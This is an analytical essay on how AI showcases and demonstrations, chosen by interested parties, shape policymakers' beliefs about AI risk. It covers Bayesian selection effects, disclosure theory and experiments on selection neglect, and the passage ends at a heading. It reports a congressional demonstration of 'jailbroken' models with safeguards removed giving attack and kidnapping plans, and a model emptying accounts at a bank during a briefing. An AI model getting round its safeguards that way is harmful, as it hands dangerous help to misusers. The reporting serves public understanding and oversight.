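# How company showcases and demonstrations shape policymakers' beliefs about AI risk

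## What a showcase is and why officials rely on them

On 13 May 2026, members of the US House Committee on Homeland Security watched Anthropic executives run Mythos, an AI model the company had held back from general release. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, recalled in the committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) that the model, on instruction, found a weakness in a bank, emptied accounts and then fixed the weakness.

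Officials often learn what AI systems can do from events, briefings and examples that someone else has chosen. Usually a company with a product to sell chooses them, though trade associations, campaign groups and government researchers do too. AI risk, meaning the chance that such systems cause serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control, is hard to observe directly, so a vivid case may strongly influence how a legislator thinks about it. There is little direct evidence on how much such cases change officials' beliefs, but logic can partly answer how much they should.

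A demonstration, or demo, shows an audience a system in use, either live or recorded. A showcase is an event, briefing or set of examples whose contents come from a party with an interest in what the audience concludes. Either can occur without the other. A panel of salespeople who only talk about a system is a showcase, while a neutral government tester who runs a model for colleagues on tasks the tester chose is giving a demonstration. A danger demonstration is meant to show that a system can do harm, and the presenter may be a developer, a critic or a public body. A success anecdote is a single story of a system working well, told without saying how many cases it was drawn from.

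A presenter with a stake in the outcome can still be honest. But even when everything in a demonstration is genuine, the audience can misjudge the system because someone chose what to show.

### The forms a showcase takes

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington nonprofit, runs an annual AI+ Expo where companies rent floor space and show their systems to visitors. SCSP's *The Countdown is On* advertised live demos and four members of Congress for the expo of 7–9 May 2026. For the next one, SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* lists booths from $2,200 for a start-up to $50,500 for 900 square feet, and advertises an audience of more than 18,000 "key decision makers". That phrase seems to cover everyone who registers, including students.

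Exhibits at an expo may get very little checking. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, a professor from Galgotias University told state television that the university had developed the robotic dog on its stand. Internet users recognised the dog as a Chinese product that sells from $1,600 (Roy, 2026, *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display*). The professor denied claiming the dog was the university's own, and the university called her "ill-informed". India's IT minister had shared footage of the dog in a post praising the country's "sovereign models". The post later disappeared, according to Alt News' *Galgotias fiasco*.

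Demo nights are shorter and more tightly curated. For The AI Collective's *AI on the Hill Demo Night*, held on Capitol Hill, the organizers planned three minutes on stage for each of five to seven start-ups and admitted guests by application. They wanted people to leave with "a renewed sense of hope and momentum" about responsible AI. A three-minute demo can show a product working once, but not how often it fails. One company in the line-up makes software for legislative offices, so the policymakers in the room were also its potential buyers.

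Gift rules partly determine the format of briefings for congressional staff. The Business Software Alliance's *AI for Government Efficiency* (2026) was a lunch session in a House office building on 16 July 2026. All four panelists on the invitation came from vendors, including OpenAI's head of government sales, and the moderator was the trade group's own legislative strategist. The organizers said they had structured the event to meet the rules on widely attended gatherings. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), staff may accept a free lunch at such an event if the organizer itself invites them, if it expects at least 25 people from outside Congress who do not all work for one organization, and if attendance relates to their official duties. These conditions do not cover what the speakers present or whether anyone on the panel disagrees with them.

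The Mythos session was a closed briefing on a model that most outsiders could not try. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions another recent briefing for the same committee, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The public learned about the May session largely from people who were in the room, namely Garbarino and an aide who spoke anonymously to GovExec for *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026).

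A showcase can also be a customer success story, with no product demonstration. OpenAI ran a pilot with the state of Pennsylvania, and Governor Josh Shapiro said that employees saved 30 hours a month with the software. *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the figure but not the number of employees behind it or how the hours were counted, so as reported it is an anecdote. Those details matter because 30 hours is nearly a fifth of a full-time working month.

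Albergotti mainly described OpenAI's plan for a Washington office that doubles as a showroom. "Our technology is our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist," said Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom for Power Brokers* (2026) reports that the floor plan includes stations where policymakers can try the tools. In Brussels, OpenAI (2026) scheduled nearly two hours of ChatGPT training and questions for EU policymakers that June. In hands-on formats like these, the host gives up some control because visitors who type their own questions choose the task.

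### Four points of selection

Before an official sees anything, someone has chosen what task the system will attempt, what setting it will work in, which of its runs the audience will hear about, and who will attend.

A task chosen for good reasons can still mislead. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of Mythos, explains why the team concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory. Critical software is prone to such errors, the ones that survive years of auditing are hard to find, software tools can confirm them automatically, and the team had long experience with them. Automatic confirmation makes the results more trustworthy, but it also makes the task unlike much of the work an official might care about, such as deciding a benefits claim, where no tool can certify that the answer is right.

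AI systems give different results on different attempts, so a presenter can choose which one to show. The most critical flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, turned up in a run that cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues write that this price "only makes sense with full hindsight", because the team made a thousand runs for just under $20,000 and could not know beforehand which would succeed. An official who heard only about the $50 run would underestimate the cost of the search by a factor of about four hundred, though the search also produced several dozen other findings. The total number of attempts, users or cases from which the examples shown were drawn is called the denominator, which the company published in this case.

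A system's setting covers its tools, its safeguards and the help it gets from people. In April 2026, a Department of Homeland Security research center gave House members a danger demonstration using "jailbroken" models, which lack their built-in safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report on the event. In the center's research, a model with safeguards refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while a model with its refusal mechanism disabled gave step-by-step instructions. Representative Garbarino asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

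The researchers explained the difference between the two kinds of model, and Representative Andy Ogles pointed out that most such tools are easy to get. But members could observe only that a model answered quickly, not whether the plans would have worked. Someone with no experience of such things would struggle to tell a bad plan from a good one if both were fluently written. The setting of the bank demonstration in May is even less clear. Garbarino's published remarks do not mention whether the bank was a replica or what defences it had.

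In Washington, different AI events tend to draw different audiences. In March 2026, more than 1,000 people attended the invite-only Hill and Valley Forum, where technology executives and officials praised AI. Two days later, labor leaders met with a few lawmakers in a hotel ballroom to plan how to fight back. Birnbaum and Seddiq's *AI schism grips Washington as Tech, Labor vie for upper hand* quotes a lobbyist who was struck by how the framing of the same technology changed "depending on the room".

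Sometimes what officials learn is filtered unintentionally. CyberScoop found that the committee's senior Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee missed the Mythos briefing. The subcommittee's leaders cited schedules and prior commitments. One of them expected a rundown from staff, so that member would hear only what staff selected from an already selective briefing.

A presenter can also fit the examples to the listener. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes introductory briefings of UK parliamentarians and their staff for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). She writes about using intuition to choose, "among many you know", the explanations and examples that will resonate with a particular person. ControlAI doesn't sell AI models, but it has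 as strong an interest in what the listener concludes as any developer does.

### Why officials depend on them

Lack of time is probably the most obvious reason officials rely on showcases. Of 184 senior congressional aides in a 2017 survey, 6% were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to consider policy, and 62% were dissatisfied, according to Brookings' *From staff cuts to lagging technology, Congress has a capacity problem*. Those figures are old, and the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* found that the share of senior staff very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise rose 20 points between 2022 and 2023. But better access to experts does not give members more time. In Britain, García Martínez notes, parliamentarians often have teams of two to five people to handle all their work. A session with a live model takes such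 an office only an hour, and the host does the preparation.

Technical staff are also scarce. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing advanced models, had about $15 million for 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger budget for CAISI, puts the cost of CAISI's assigned work at $84 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says Britain's equivalent has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

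Government experts can help legislators only if the experts' findings reach them. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. This left legislators with one fewer source for a second opinion on a company's demonstration. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to allow as much publication as possible.

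Even a well-staffed office cannot test a model it cannot run. GovExec reported that in May 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks, lacked full access to Mythos, while the National Security Agency had it. The problem extends beyond Mythos. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep proprietary control over key information. According to IFP, the briefings policymakers do get tend to be "high-level and sanitized".

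Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that staffers can become better informed "by staying home and using AI". He is largely right about models already on sale, since staffers who try a model themselves see the failures that a presenter would leave out. But they can't try a model that its developer hasn't released.

### Showcases can lower or raise perceived risk

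Many showcases tend to make AI look safe. SCSP's *The Moment to Define the Future of Technology is Now* promises an expo that "showcases America’s prime position to win". A tool that works on cue, with a friendly engineer beside it, looks useful and under control.

The Mythos briefing raised perceived risk, which also benefited the developer. The committee aide came away convinced that federal agencies must be able to "responsibly access and deploy the most advanced U.S. models" before adversaries exploit the same weaknesses. Alarm about the technology had become a reason to use it and to listen to the firm that makes it. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treats Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness, but objects that a private company was deciding alone which critical infrastructure to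 defend first. This does not make the warning false, but a frightening demonstration deserves the same questions about how it was selected as a flattering one.

### Attention, belief and public position

People who say that a showcase "worked" may mean that officials gave the subject their time (attention), changed their minds about what is true (belief), or said, signed or voted for something (public position). One can happen without the others. For example, Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, gave Mythos his attention by planning a hearing on it, although he had missed the demonstration.

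Garbarino did see it and called it "scary", according to The News International's *It's scary* (2026). But in the interview that the House Homeland Security Committee published, he said "I don't think we should slow down", while supporting testing, guardrails and a federal law that overrides state rules. His fear was therefore a poor guide to his position on slowing AI development. His remarks are also not enough to tell how far the demonstration changed his beliefs. He may well have arrived in May already worried, since one of his subcommittees had heard testimony from an Anthropic security researcher in December 2025 and he had questioned the jailbroken models himself in April.

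An official can be aware of AI risk without knowing what position to take. As one British parliamentarian told García Martínez, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." More than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's statement by February 2026, and García Martínez reports that support came more easily after the first 40 or 50, once members saw trusted colleagues involved. Some later supporters may have signed more because they trusted a colleague than because they had changed their view of AI. Signatures are easy to count, but measuring belief requires asking officials what they think before and after the event, and preferably also asking officials who never attended.

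## What a chosen example can prove

Suppose an official watches an AI system complete a task and wants to judge how good the system is. For simplicity, assume the system is either strong and succeeds on 90% of such tasks, or weak and succeeds on 20%, and that the official initially considers the two equally likely. How much one success should change that belief depends heavily on how the presenter chose what to show.

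### The likelihood ratio

Evidence supports a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If a strong system succeeds on a randomly chosen task with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.2, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 in favour of the strong system. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would be worthless, because the official would have been just as likely to see it whether the claim was true or false.

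Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what the official believed beforehand. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. One random success raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%. A random failure would have multiplied the odds by 0.1 / 0.8, or one eighth, lowering the belief to 11%.

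People who start from different beliefs should multiply their odds by the same number. A colleague who gave the strong system only a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) should end at odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. So an official who leaves a demonstration unconvinced may have weighed it as well as one who leaves enthusiastic. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) built a theory of "good news" on this property. In this theory, one observation is more favourable than another, whatever the observer believed before, exactly when its likelihood ratio in favour of higher quality is greater. News is neutral if it is equally probable at every level of quality.

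### One success out of ten

Now suppose the presenter tried ten tasks in advance and shows one that worked. The audience sees the same thing on the screen as before, but learns only that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. A strong system would almost certainly have a success to show, since it fails all ten tasks about once in ten billion times. A weak system fails all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10), so it has a success to show 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 / 0.89, or 1.12, and the official's belief should rise from 50% to just 53%.

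| Attempts behind the one success shown | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the strong system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 2.75 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.05 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 50% |

With twenty attempts, the success is very nearly what Milgrom calls neutral news, meaning that it should barely change an official's beliefs. An official who treats a chosen success as a random one, a mistake called selection neglect, will still end up at 82%.

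The audience usually doesn't know how many attempts the presenter made. If the official thinks it equally likely that the presenter made one attempt or picked from ten, the ratio is about 1.7 and the official's belief comes to 63%. That is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about the presenter's habits rather than on anything in the demonstration.

Watching a system live rules out edited video, but it helps less than one might expect. If a system tends to give the same result whenever it gets the same task, the presenter can try ten tasks in rehearsal, find the one that works, and then run that one in front of the audience.

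The same arithmetic applies to critics. A weak system is 8 times as likely as a strong one to fail a randomly chosen task, so one such failure should raise the probability that the system is weak from 50% to 89%. But a critic who tries ten tasks will find at least one failure even in a strong system 65% of the time. If the critic shows only that failure, the probability should rise to only about 61%. A single embarrassing chatbot answer passed round a committee has often been selected this way.

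The presenter can fix this by reporting the results of all ten runs. If nine worked, the odds in favour of the strong system are about 95,000 to 1. If two worked, they are about 830,000 to 1 against it. These odds are so extreme partly because the example allows only two kinds of system, while a real one could lie anywhere between them. Even so, a believable count of successes and failures is far more informative than a polished run, and it takes less time to present.

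### Existence claims and rate claims

A hand-picked example can prove an existence claim, which is a claim that a system can do something at least once. If a system cannot do something, nobody can show a genuine case of it, however many times they try, so one genuine success is enough. For example, the flaw Mythos found in OpenBSD is real even though the search involved a thousand runs.

A rate claim is about how often a system does something, including how often it fails. A chosen success is almost no evidence for such a claim, as the ten attempts showed. Someone deciding whether to buy software for a benefits office needs to know the rate, because the office will use the software on every case.

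Presenters can imply that a system usually does something without saying anything false. "It can find flaws that experts missed for years" means only that there are such cases, but listeners may hear a statement about its typical performance. The word "can" is therefore worth watching for in any briefing, since it leaves out how often the system succeeds.

A demonstration that something is possible proves only what the audience saw. The "jailbroken" models that House members tried proved that a model without safeguards will answer a question about kidnapping, but not that the answer would help a kidnapper more than an ordinary web search. Similarly, a model that breaks into a replica of a bank has shown that it can break into that replica. How much this implies about real banks depends on how closely the replica's defences match theirs, which the demonstration can't show.

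Danger demonstrations therefore have a logical advantage over reassuring ones. Many warnings are claims that something can happen, which one genuine case can prove. Calling a system safe is a claim that it very rarely fails, and no single case can come close to proving that. But once an official accepts that a harmful act is possible, most of the remaining questions are about how often an attempt succeeds, how much skill and money it takes, and how often defenders stop it. A danger demonstration is as weak on those questions as a sales demonstration, so its logical advantage is not a reason to give it more weight in policy.

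### How many clean runs a safety claim needs

If a system has no failures in n random, independent runs, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the chance of n clean runs in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ when each run fails with probability p. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is just under 5%. So if all 300 runs were clean, either the failure rate is below about 1% or something with less than a 5% chance has happened.

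At 95% confidence, one run without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. An official who watched one run a minute for eight hours a day would need more than sixty working days to see them all.

The rule also works only if the tester counts every run. If the tester saw one failure in 300 and left it out as a glitch, the upper limit should be about 1.6% instead of 1%. The runs need to differ too, because 300 runs of nearly the same request are closer to one observation than to 300. And they need to resemble the conditions the claim is about. A random sample of ordinary requests may give a fair estimate of how often a system makes mistakes for ordinary users. But an attacker will search for the unusual request that gets past its safeguards, so even a long record without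 failures on ordinary requests is probably weak evidence that the system resists misuse.

### What an audience can infer from silence

A careful audience can also learn from what the presenter leaves out. Around 1980, economists showed that this could, in principle, completely cancel the effect of selective presentation.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the clearest illustration. A seller has a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, can state it at no cost and cannot lie, but may be vague. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Since being vague never gets the seller a better price,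 the seller gives the true number.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but not misreport any. Buyers assume the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the best policy is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of this research by Dranove and Jin (2010), describes how the best firm discloses first to stand out from the rest, then the second best does the same, and so on until only the worst stays silent.

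Grossman proved this result for a single seller whom the buyer has never dealt with and never will again, so it doesn't depend on rival sellers. He chose that case because the temptation to mislead is strongest there, and he noted that new products often have only one seller. An unreleased AI model fits that description well.

If the argument held for showcases, it would change the ten-run example. Suppose the audience knows that a developer has verifiable records of ten runs and could show all of them. A developer with nine successes would publish all nine, one with eight would publish all eight to avoid being mistaken for one with seven, and so on. An official who saw a single success should then infer that the other nine runs failed, and should be almost sure that the system is weak. The earlier figure of 53% applies when the presenter could not show more than one run.

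Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer isn't fooled but learns less than without that limit. A three-minute slot at a demo night works the same way, because developers with excellent and poor records can both cite the time limit as their reason for showing a single run.

### Where unravelling fails

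Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result and report that, in practice, sellers often don't disclose everything. Restaurants, for example, usually didn't reveal their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to. AI showcases break several of these assumptions, some badly.

The most serious problem is that the audience often doesn't know what evidence exists. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can tell when the seller is hiding something. Milgrom left the case where the buyer can't tell for others to explore. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) studies company managers who withhold forecasts that would move the share price. If investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, they have less reason to assume the worst, so managers can conceal bad news by staying silent.

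Suppose we change the running example so that there is a 50% chance that the developer has tested its system thoroughly enough to know whether it is strong or weak. The developer publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so it stays silent about a strong system half the time and about a weak one every time. An official who hears nothing should lower their belief that the system is strong from 50% to 33%, not to zero. If the official is 90% sure that the developer ran the tests, that belief should fall to 9%. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from knowing that a test took place, even if they never see its results.

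Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that managers may release information they had withheld after investors learn bad news independently, to show that things aren't as bad as people fear. The timing then reveals that they had the information all along. An independent test that found a problem with an AI system could similarly prompt a company to disclose what it knows, but only if someone outside the company is able to run one.

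Disclosure may also be costly. Dranove and Jin cite models in which this cost leads only sellers above a certain quality to disclose, so those who stay silent have a mixture of middling and poor products. With AI, the main obstacle is often the need for secrecy rather than the expense. A developer whose model has found security flaws that nobody has fixed has a good reason not to publish them. An audience that accepts this reason, as it probably should, can no longer assume that silence means the worst results. But a developer with disappointing results can give the same reason, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

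Some claims are also too vague for anyone to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a third party can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A third party could likewise check the claim "Our model completed 43 of these 50 tasks", but "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's boast until someone specifies the harm, the conditions and the acceptable rate.

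Some viewers don't draw the sceptical inference at all. Dranove and Jin note that people may ignore a disclosure, fail to understand it, or think too well of a seller who stays silent. Any of these lets a weak seller gain by saying little. Congress hears from companies' critics as well as from companies, and these rival presenters might fill the gaps. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts found that such competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough when the decision maker is neither. Experiments can test how many real viewers are naive in this way.

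In the basic model, quality also has a single dimension, so everyone agrees which news is bad. But an AI system's skill at breaking into computers alarms an official worried about misuse and appeals to one who wants better cyber defences. A developer might withhold a result because it seems too weak or because it seems too dangerous, so "assume the worst about what they left out" is poor guidance.

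Finally, firms may all have reason to stay silent about a risk their products share. Dranove and Jin observe that no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all brands. Developers could have a similar motive to stay silent about a risk common to all advanced AI systems, although some have publicised such risks themselves.

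### Steering a rational audience by choosing the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a presenter can gain by choosing the right test, even when the audience knows about every test and sees every result. In the paper's model, the audience knows exactly how the chosen test works, and the presenter reports the result truthfully whatever it is.

Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge convicts nobody, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an imperfect investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows there is a 50% chance of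 guilt, and so convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

The example carries over to AI with the same numbers. A legislator will support using an AI system in public services if they think it is at least 50% likely to be safe enough, and they initially put the chance at 30%. The developer picks a test that every safe system passes, along with three in seven unsafe ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which moves the legislator's odds from 3:7 to 1:1, just enough to win their support. The legislator therefore supports the system 60% of the time, compared with 30% under a perfect test. The developer's test would not be hard to design, since a set of fairly easy tasks would be enough.

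The test does not shift the legislator's belief on average. The belief is 50% after a pass and zero after a fail, and the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 30%. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any test. But the legislator's vote is a yes or a no, and the developer has arranged for a pass to be just convincing enough to change it.

This also makes a little independent information unusually valuable after a pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that an incriminating result leaves the judge exactly undecided, so learning even slightly more would help. Likewise, a weak second test run by someone else could reverse the legislator's decision.

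The model assumes that the presenter can't bury a bad result, which is often untrue of showcases. But the paper proves that a presenter who can conceal results from a rational audience never does better than one in the model. It also gives an example that fits the assumption, limited trial versions of software, where the firm decides which features to include but users see the results for themselves. *Demonstrations and Price Competition in New Product Release* (Boleslavsky, Cotton and Gurnani, 2015) likewise assumes that a firm controls how informative its product demonstration is. Officials who try an AI model at a company's office choose their own questions, but the company chooses which version they use.

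How much a study can steer a policymaker depends on the decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a well-meaning politician choosing a point on a continuous scale, such as how strict a rule should be. A slanted study has no special advantage here. The lobbyist does best by funding a fully revealing study if the two sides' interests are close enough, and no study if they are far apart.

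Yet industry-funded studies often do seem to favour the industry. The paper suggests that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that the real incentives differ from those in its simple example. Theory can't show which explanation applies to officials watching AI showcases. That depends partly on whether people correct for selection when they know, or could guess, that someone chose the cases they see.

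## Experiments on how people weigh chosen cases

People often fail to correct for selection even when they know exactly how it works. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this at the University of Bonn. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, adding lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants passed a quiz on the rules before they started, and could earn up to €18 for an accurate estimate.

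In one round, participants typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two numbers were missing. The computer would have shown them if they were above 100, so each had to be 50, 70 or 90, and the best guess for each was 70. Including two 70s lowers the estimate to 110, which was also the true answer. A control group of 38 people who saw the two 70s gave a mean estimate of 109.8. The 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers gave a mean estimate of 119.4.

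Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 means the person fully allowed for the missing numbers and 1 means they simply averaged the visible ones. Over eight rounds, people who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. As a rough illustration, the official who sees one success picked from ten attempts would put the chance that the system is strong at 53% if they fully corrected for the selection, 82% if they ignored it, and about 67% if they were halfway between.

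But few people consistently made a partial correction. Across three versions of the task, just over half of the participants who were given selected numbers answered consistently enough for Enke to identify their method. Of these, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. If officials are similar, two committee members could watch the same demonstration and form very different beliefs because only one of them thought about the attempts they weren't shown.

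### Why people overlook what they don't see

Enke ran further versions of the task, with about 75 people in each, to test whether participants had thought about the missing numbers but struggled to allow for them, or had never thought about them. In one version, the computer left numbers out at random, so there was no selection to correct and participants only had to count each missing number as 100. They ignored the missing numbers about as often as before. In another, Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, using values such as 104 and 148 in place of a row of 130s. More people neglected the missing numbers, even though these were no harder to work out.

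An on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut neglect of them by about half, while feedback on six earlier rounds made no difference. Much of the problem therefore seems to be inattention. Like the participants, who were busy averaging awkward numbers, an official who is busy following a technical demonstration may never think to ask about other runs, even if the answer would be easy to understand. Giving someone in the room the job of asking would probably help.

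Enke's participants may have had no reason to be suspicious of a computer, whereas everyone knows that a salesperson chooses what to show, so advertising is a better test of whether people correct for selection. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that investment companies mostly advertise their better funds, with the median advertised fund at or above the 79th percentile for performance. In their experiments, novice investors and financial professionals both treated the advertised results as typical, despite the sales motive, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. A simple cue about the wider set of funds removed the bias when the advertiser was a large, well-known company.

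### Learning from other people's successes

Officials also learn from customers who have already adopted a product. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied a similar situation with 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. Each participant decided whether to invest in projects that succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Participants could see only one of the dice. A rational investor who didn't care about risk would invest only if that die showed 9 or 10, which happens 20% of the time.

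Participants could also consult a growing record of how other people's projects had turned out. One group's record covered every project, while another's covered only the projects that someone had chosen to invest in after seeing a different die. These projects were better than average because the earlier investors had picked them for their high numbers. In the last five rounds, people with the full record invested 28% of the time, compared with 36% for people with the selected record. The instructions had explained the dice to everyone, so participants could have worked out the right strategy without the record.

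In a third group, a computer replaced one of the three players. It could see all three dice, so it invested only in successes. Participants knew this, but the human players' investment rate still rose to about 42%. Better judgement by the earlier investors made the record look better, which misled the people who learned from it even more.

Customer success stories about AI could mislead in the same way. Suppose the first agencies to try a tool have clean data, simple cases and enthusiastic staff. They may get excellent results and report them honestly, but an agency without those advantages should expect worse results. The more skilfully a vendor picks its pilot sites, the larger this gap will be.

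The bias disappeared when investors saw the same die as the people whose results they were studying. The record of projects with a 7 on that die was then a fair guide to the next project with a 7. An official who hears a success story could similarly ask why that customer adopted the tool and whether the same reasons apply to their own agency.

In a second, online experiment, Barron and colleagues estimated how far each person ignored selection, and found that an overwhelming majority did so at least partly. People made the mistake less often when the process that produced the data was simpler. Barron and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Esponda and Vespa, in which each participant sat on a committee with two computer players and voted on risky projects. The computers' votes depended partly on whether a project was good, so participants saw a selected sample of past projects,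 and they again tended to neglect the selection.

In these experiments, fixed rules or other investors' choices decided what people saw, but a developer can also stay silent on purpose. The unravelling result depends on the audience assuming the worst about silence, and Jin, Luca and Martin tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. Senders tended to disclose good information and withhold worse information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they had repeated feedback. If officials are similarly trusting, a developer can gain by not mentioning a poor test result, even when everyone knows that the test took place.

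### Stories last longer than statistics

An official may vote on a bill months after watching a demonstration, so what they remember matters as much as their first reaction. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked 985 people online to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. For one product, participants got a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they got a story in the form of a single review, with several sentences about the customer's experience, such as a restaurant visit with stale fish and a rude waiter. They gave estimates immediately and again a day later.

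| Average change in belief, in percentage points | Immediately | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 |

Statistics had slightly more influence than stories at first, as they should have, since they summarised more reviews. Both immediate changes in belief were close to what Bayes' rule implies if one ignores the descriptive details in the stories, so people didn't overreact to the stories when they read them. But a day later they had forgotten most of the statistics, and the stories had more than twice as much influence. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that statistics lost 73% of their influence on average, compared with 32% for stories.

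When asked what they remembered, 61% of participants correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative, but only 27% did so for a statistic. This suggests that a presenter may not be able to fix a selective demonstration by reporting the denominator. An official may hear that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, weigh that properly the same afternoon, and a day later remember mainly the success. The experiment measured forgetting over only one day and used hypothetical products, so its percentages are not a sound basis for predicting what a legislator will remember after six months.

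In *Stories, statistics, and memory*, a short summary for a policy audience, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) recommend pairing statistics with anecdotes that fit them and presenting statistics close to the time of the decision. For an AI briefing, that might mean describing a typical failure alongside the failure rate and sending the figures again shortly before a vote. They also found that stories lose their advantage when people hear many similar ones. A demonstration at an expo full of similar booths may therefore be much less memorable than a private briefing on a single model.

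A story can keep some of its influence after people learn that it is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, gave 1,500 people an analyst's recommendation about each of four hypothetical companies, adding a supporting story for two of them. For half of the companies, each participant then learned that the recommendation was really about a different company, so the right response was to ignore it. These recommendations still moved beliefs by about 1 percentage point without a story and 4.2 points with one. The extra effect of a story remained even when people knew from the start that the information was irrelevant, but vanished when the researchers made the stories neutral in tone. Participants were also more confident in their beliefs after a false story than after a false recommendation alone, although those beliefs were further from the truth.

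These effects are small, and a correction removes most of a story's influence. Half of the participants watched videos instead of reading text, which is slightly closer to watching a demonstration. Stories moved beliefs by 5.2 points on video and 3.3 in text. But recommendations without a story were also somewhat more persuasive on video, and the extra effect of adding a story was not significantly larger on video than in text. This is at most weak evidence that seeing something is especially persuasive. Musolff and colleagues also cite a study by Thaler and colleagues, in which experts were much more likely to use words instead of numbers when they wanted to persuade rather than inform.

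### Officials, confidence and good news

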